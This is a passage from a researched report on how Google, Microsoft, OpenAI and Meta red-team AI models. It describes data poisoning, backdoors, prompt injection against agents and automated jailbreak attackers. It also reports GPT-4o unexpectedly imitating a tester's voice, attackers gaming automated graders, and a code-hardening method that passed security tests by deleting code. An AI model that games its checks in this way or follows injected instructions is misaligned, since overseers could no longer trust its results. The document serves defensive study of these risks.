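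Some of these attacks take few resources. Fabian and Crisp cited research suggesting that an attacker who controls 0.01% of a model's training data can poison the model. Yet they expected most attacks on AI systems to be ordinary cyber threats. Even against backdoors and poisoning, they recommended ordinary controls, such as restricting who can change a model. Siva Kumar drew much the same conclusion from the video application.

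### How the two Google teams work together

Google pairs its AI specialists with its security red team because several of the six attacks require access that an outsider doesn't have. Fabian said in Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* that few people can both break into a network and poison a model. In his fictional example, the security team compromises an employee's account to get into Google's internal systems, and the AI specialists then find a model there and plant a backdoor in it.

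Google's AI red team uses intelligence about real attackers to choose which ones to imitate, but little exists for AI, so the team also has to guess what attackers will try next. An attack on a model may need new research to make a published theory work in practice, whereas a security tester can often exploit a flaw as soon as they find it. Afterwards, the teams write a narrative of the attack for the defenders, the system's owners and Google's leadership.

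*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the limits on these exercises. The testers may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They create artificial accounts so that they never touch real customer data, and they log everything they do. Defenders can use the log to tell an exercise from a real attack, and later to see what they missed.

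Microsoft has kept its AI and conventional red teams in separate organisations, while Fabian has led both teams at Google. Bryan told CSO Online that Microsoft's two teams increasingly work together because AI agents combine the risks of ordinary software and AI.

### Agents as targets and as attackers

In March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt argued that prompt injection is much more dangerous with agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Hidden instructions that once produced a bad summary can now misdirect a system that reads business documents, orders food or unlocks a front door. They write that a model on its own is rarely an attractive target except for theft, and that most security problems appear only when a company connects it to data and lets it act. Like Westerhoff at Microsoft, they compare attacking a model to social engineering, the security term for manipulating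 people.

In August, Fabian expected ransomware gangs to be the first attackers to adopt AI agents, because they care more about speed and volume than precision. Spies pursuing a single target have more to lose if an unpredictable agent gives them away. He also predicted that within six to twelve months, freely downloadable models, whose safeguards criminals can remove, would hack as well as the leading models did in August.

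He advises red teams to build their own attacking agent. They can start by automating one stage of an exercise, such as reconnaissance, and add one module at a time until the parts can run a whole attack together. He thinks defenders have advantages because they know their own networks and can use the same tools first.

Fabian thought they had a short time to prepare and said there was still little intelligence about what real attackers were building. More came within weeks, in September, when Google's threat analysts described attackers building agents that scan systems, fix their own failures and collect passwords with little human direction, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). Riley reported in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) that one such theft took less than six hours.

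### Can anyone contain prompt injection?

Siva Kumar and his coauthors are fairly hopeful about prompt injection. In the 2025 paper they predict that engineers will largely bring it under control but never eliminate it, as has happened with the buffer overflow. A buffer overflow occurs when a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess spills into other parts of memory, which sometimes lets an attacker run their own code. The comparison is reasonable to a degree, because in both cases a computer treats an attacker's data as instructions. Fabian and Crisp describe the same confusion in language models, which can't tell a developer's instructions from a user's text.

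In 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Microsoft's own web server software through a buffer overflow caused by a single line of code. In 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and the work grew into a system of checks throughout development. Siva Kumar and colleagues reported in their 2020 paper that known vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. That figure covers all kinds of flaws, but it shows why someone at Microsoft might expect patient engineering to work again.

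Fabian has not made a comparable forecast. In 2023 he and Crisp warned that some attacks on AI have no simple fix and that prompt attacks may need several layers of defence. His later comparison with social engineering suggests a less hopeful outlook, since companies have warned staff about phishing for decades and people still fall for it. His Google colleague Gavish (2026) put it more bluntly in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

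Microsoft and Google both recommend layers of defence, and neither expects a complete fix. Siva Kumar described red teaming in SC Media as "a continuous game of cat and mouse". The companies disagree about how much danger will remain once the defences are in place. The practical aim in the 2025 paper is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. In his August article, Fabian expects AI to make attacks much cheaper, which would make that aim harder to achieve.

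OpenAI's internal system GPT-Red, which learns by attacking other models, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to CX Today's *OpenAI and Microsoft Double Down Cyber Defense as Autonomous Threats Accelerate*. These figures compare two kinds of attacker and don't measure how often finished products fail, but they suggest that a product can hold up well against human testers and still be vulnerable to an automated attacker. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to strengthen its defences. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes attackers moving from direct chat prompts to instructions hidden in the material that agents read.

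The comparison with buffer overflows may also be too optimistic. A programmer can check exactly whether an input is too long, but there is no exact test for whether a sentence in an email is information or an order. Siva Kumar's forecast looks more plausible if protection comes from limiting what agents may do. An agent that can't send money or open confidential files will do little damage when someone fools it, although it will also be less useful. The evidence so far fits Gavish's description better, but the Microsoft forecast has no date, and controlling buffer overflows took years.

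## How have OpenAI and Meta involved outsiders in testing their models?

By July 2026, when Microsoft announced its alliance of university labs, OpenAI had been inviting outsiders to attack its unreleased models for more than four years. Meta, by contrast, relied heavily on its own staff to test Llama, its family of downloadable models. It then published many of the tests, along with filters that developers could add to their products.

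### From 23 researchers to a standing network

OpenAI's external red teaming began with DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. In February 2022 the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to release the system only to trusted users at first. OpenAI agreed and let in about 400 people, for non-commercial use only. By contrast, it had sold businesses access to GPT-3, an earlier text generator, while scholars were still probing that model for bias.

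The testers had changed how OpenAI released a product, although the company soon loosened the limit. By May, early users had made more than 3 million pictures, and OpenAI was ready to admit up to 1,000 more people a week, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times. They had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour.

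The testers' findings depended partly on their backgrounds. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent and, with added tools, to find somewhere to have it made. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested it in English and Farsi and found that it invented names, numbers and events more often in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me".

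OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a public report on the model's risks and testing, that its selection of outside testers was lopsided. It had chosen people for their research or professional experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably steered the testing towards risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

OpenAI then announced its Red Teaming Network on 19 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). It wanted experts it could call on at any stage of development, rather than having to recruit again before each big launch. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, including child safety, anthropology and biometrics. It looked for people with expertise, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical skill.

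Members might work as little as five hours a year. OpenAI decided who tested what and paid members for each project. They could still publish their own research, but they tested under non-disclosure agreements, and some of that work could stay confidential indefinitely. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

### How a campaign works

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, divide a red teaming campaign into four steps, the first of which is choosing the testers. OpenAI's staff work out who might cause what harm to whom, and set the first priorities because they have already seen early results from the model. Outside experts then refine or widen these priorities. For GPT-4, they included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, OpenAI needed testers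 who understood misleading pictures and bias.

The second step is deciding which version of the model the testers see. Each choice hides something.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage | It is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and what further training has added | It does not show how safe the finished product will be |
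| Before release, with safeguards on both the model and the product | Whether filters around the model also work | OpenAI may not yet be detecting abuse and acting on it |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including connected tools | The public already has it |

OpenAI ran into the first drawback with GPT-4. The company's experts struggled to draw worrying behaviour out of the base model, which had learned only to predict text, so OpenAI focused on versions with further training.

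In the third step, OpenAI gives the testers an interface and instructions. Testers with direct programming access can send large numbers of prompts, while those using the ordinary product see what customers see. A specialised platform can show several answers side by side. When OpenAI looks for unknown risks, it often lets testers explore freely. For more structured tests, it specifies the threat in advance. Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why.

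In the last step, OpenAI turns the outside testers' findings into tests it can repeat. Staff first decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. OpenAI then bases an automated test on the testers' prompts. When testers found gaps in how DALL-E 3 handled sexual images, self-harm and misinformation, for instance, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like theirs and then to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote them.

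OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes each phase of outside testing for a model that could hold a spoken conversation. More than 100 outsiders from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested it between March and June 2024. They were a much broader group than the one that tested GPT-4. Ten people tested an early version, 30 tested a version with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases, the final one on the iPhone app.

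During testing, the model occasionally imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. In one recording it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. A fraudster could exploit that ability, and an ordinary user would find it unnerving. OpenAI trained the model to use only approved voices and built a filter that ends the conversation if the model uses any other. The filter caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's own tests. The case shows how outsiders can help, since a standard test would probably not have covered a risk that nobody expected.

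### What the authors admit

The white paper acknowledges several problems with this kind of testing. The results describe a model at one moment, and companies keep changing models after release. The work is expensive, and thinking like an attacker can distress the people who do it. A newly discovered jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks. Seeing a model early may also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Anthropic already has this problem with its tests for novel weapons.

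Red teaming alone also can't establish how likely a model is to cause harm or how severe the harm would be, as OpenAI told the US standards agency in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). An expert who gets a harmful answer after an afternoon's work has shown that the model can produce one, but not how often an ordinary user would get it.

That is in tension with the talk in which Ahmad called red teaming a measurement tool for tracking risks over time. Both can be true if the measuring happens in the fourth step, when OpenAI runs the same test on each new model. The quality of the measurement would then depend on which findings the company chooses to turn into tests.

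### What people do and what models do

In her talk, Ahmad also argued for combining automation, which can generate test cases in bulk, with human experts, who notice subtler dangers. She gave the example of "visual synonyms", innocent-sounding descriptions that get an image generator to produce a forbidden picture. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) introduced her white paper and a study of automated red teaming.

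*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses a common failing of automated attackers, which tend either to find one trick that works and repeat it or to try many different things that don't work. The researchers therefore separated choosing a goal from achieving it.

First, a language model writes a varied list of goals, each with a question for grading the result. One harmless goal is to make a chatbot urge its user to exercise daily, and the question is whether the answer does so. For harmful requests, the researchers took their goals from a collection of attempts by Anthropic's human testers. They then trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The reward is a product of four scores:

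reward = success × closeness to an example × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

The closeness score applies only to the first attack in a series, and the difference score applies only to later ones. Because the scores are multiplied, an attacker can't offset a failure on one with a high score on another. The difference score is one minus the attack's similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Before comparing two attacks, the researchers remove the part of each text's numerical representation that reflects its goal. Otherwise the attacker could earn credit for variety by asking for the same kind of satirical column about a new crime.

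The target was GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained by an older method elicited unsafe answers 96% of the time, but its attacks were nearly identical, scoring 0.02 for diversity. The full new method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 but almost never succeeded. In tests of prompt injection, the new method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

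The jailbreak result is weaker than it looks. The multi-step attackers' success rate fell to 3% when the researchers checked whether an attack had achieved its assigned goal, rather than only whether it had set off OpenAI's general filter for harmful text. The attackers had mostly learned to produce anything the filter would flag. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker may succeed by fooling the grader, as happened when Microsoft's toolkit accepted a misspelt password. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

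So in 2024 people were still needed to supply ideas and to check what counted as success. OpenAI's later system GPT-Red, which outperforms human testers, weakens the case for paying people to try one trick after another. It does less to replace someone like Pakzad, who knew which questions to ask in Farsi and could tell that the names in the answers were invented.

### Who decides which risks count?

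One of Ahmad's stated aims is independence. In her white paper, she argues that outside experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Critics doubt that people whom a company selects and pays can do this. Leonard Tang, who runs Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that models need a third-party tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". His own firm did not meet that standard when it tested GPT-4o, because OpenAI paid for the work.

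OpenAI's control over the testing is probably a bigger problem than its payments to testers. Unpaid testing would favour people who can afford to work for nothing, and the white paper calls for fair pay. But OpenAI sets the first priorities, chooses the testers and the version they see, judges whether a finding breaks its policies, and decides whether to release the model. A system card includes the findings that OpenAI selected, and testers who know of others have usually signed non-disclosure agreements.

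Some GPT-4 testers called for more testing. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that this kind of testing had to go further. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told Murgia that testing must continue after release because systems behave differently in real use. She proposed a public register of incidents, like those for consumer fraud. Many testers nevertheless thought OpenAI had been rigorous. Lauren Kahn, who studied how GPT-4 might help with attacks on military systems, saw its answers become considerably safer over the months of testing.

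Ahmad and colleagues concede much of the critics' case. They write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and a way to hold companies accountable for the risks that testers find. They also want the public to have more say in how models should behave. In 2024 OpenAI set its own threshold, which allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and it scored that risk itself. OpenAI also worried that the term "red team" could give "false assurances", and said it was looking for clearer words.

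The DALL-E 2 release and the GPT-4o voice filter show that OpenAI has acted on what outsiders told it, but neither remedy required OpenAI to give up much. A better test of Ahmad's aim would be a case in which testers advised against a profitable release, though the public could judge such a case only if it knew what they had advised.

### Meta's open tools

In December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, a project that opened much more of its testing to inspection. The name combines red, for attackers, with blue, for defenders. Companies that build on Llama run it in their own products, where Meta can't fix problems for them, so they need tests to find weaknesses and safeguards to install when they find one.

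In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to Llama 3. They tested for eight risks, published every part of the tests that didn't need human participants, and released three safeguards. Prompt Guard detects prompt injection, Code Shield catches insecure code, and Llama Guard 3 blocks harmful requests. Prompt injection worked against the largest model, Llama 3 405B, in 22% of test cases, about the same rate as for competing models. Prompt Guard reduced that rate significantly.

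Anyone can rerun these tests and challenge the results, whereas OpenAI's testers generally can't help outsiders do so. But because the tests are published, later models may learn the answers from their training data, a risk that Anthropic's unpublished cyber tests avoid. Meta's team tried to limit the problem by having software generate new puzzles.

The defensive half of the project has a larger gap. Prompt Guard protects developers against prompt injection, so they have good reason to install it. Wan and colleagues recommend Llama Guard to cloud companies that host Llama, where it can stop an attacker, but a criminal running a private copy of the model has no reason to install it.

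They offered reassurance mainly by comparison, judging the risks from Llama 3 to be similar to those from other leading models, open and closed. Human graders rated the persuasiveness of its spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one person), giving Llama 3 405B 2.62 out of 5 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. But equally capable models can carry different risks, because OpenAI can cut off an abusive customer while Meta can't recall a downloaded model. The overall danger can also grow without any company appearing to add to it if each measures itself against the others.

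### The Llama 3 uplift study

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 405B would help people carry out a cyberattack. The 62 participants were Meta employees rather than outsiders. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge using only ordinary resources such as search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model's help. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack they completed, from scouting the network to gaining greater control of the machine, and how long each phase took.

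With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved under two minutes per phase. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

The study concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent, and its evidence can't support much more than that. Participants did one challenge unaided and then another with the model, so practice could have improved their second result. Some were also short of time because the session ran into their meetings, which could have lowered it. Without a group that did both challenges unaided, nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the model. The paper also acknowledges that individual results varied so much that the study could have detected only a large uplift.

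In the same paper, the team saw no evidence that AI outperformed conventional methods at finding flaws in real software, but less than two years later, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of such flaws.

### The dispute over insecure code

Meta's longest-running test checks whether a model writes insecure code. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), a program called the Insecure Code Detector searches open-source software for known bad practices. For each flaw it finds, the model either continues the code from the ten lines before the flaw or follows an instruction to write code that does the same job. The detector then checks whether the model's version is insecure too. The test covers eight programming languages and 50 types of weakness.

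A manual check found that the detector flagged only 79% of the insecure code, and that 96% of the code it flagged was insecure. Llama 3 405B's published failure rate on tests of continuing existing code was 30.55%. If the detector's error rates were the same on those tests, the true figure would be about 37%.

The detector relies on static analysis, which examines code without running it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) criticizes this way of scoring models, citing a case in which another static analyser, CodeQL, passed code that contained a vulnerability. Scoring security separately from usefulness can also reward a model for doing nothing. In one case, a method for making code safer deleted everything except an import and the first line of a function, and the result would have passed every security test. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) adds that even several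 static analysers together can miss a substantial number of flaws, and discusses attacking the running program as a further check.

Both objections apply to Meta's test, though Wan and colleagues partly anticipated them. They acknowledged that it looks for obviously insecure practices, not subtle bugs, and they reported the quality of the code alongside its security, which should expose a model that writes nothing useful. The test still misses flaws the detector can't recognise. Because the detector also picks the examples, the test is built around the weaknesses the detector can find. The scores are reasonable for comparing models on common mistakes, but a good score doesn't mean that a model's code is safe to use.

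For Muse Spark, one of the models that followed Llama, Meta's staff worked on monitoring as well as tests. Monitoring can catch misuse that testers didn't anticipate, but a company can do it only where it can see how people use the model. Meta could never see how people used the copies of Llama they downloaded and ran themselves.
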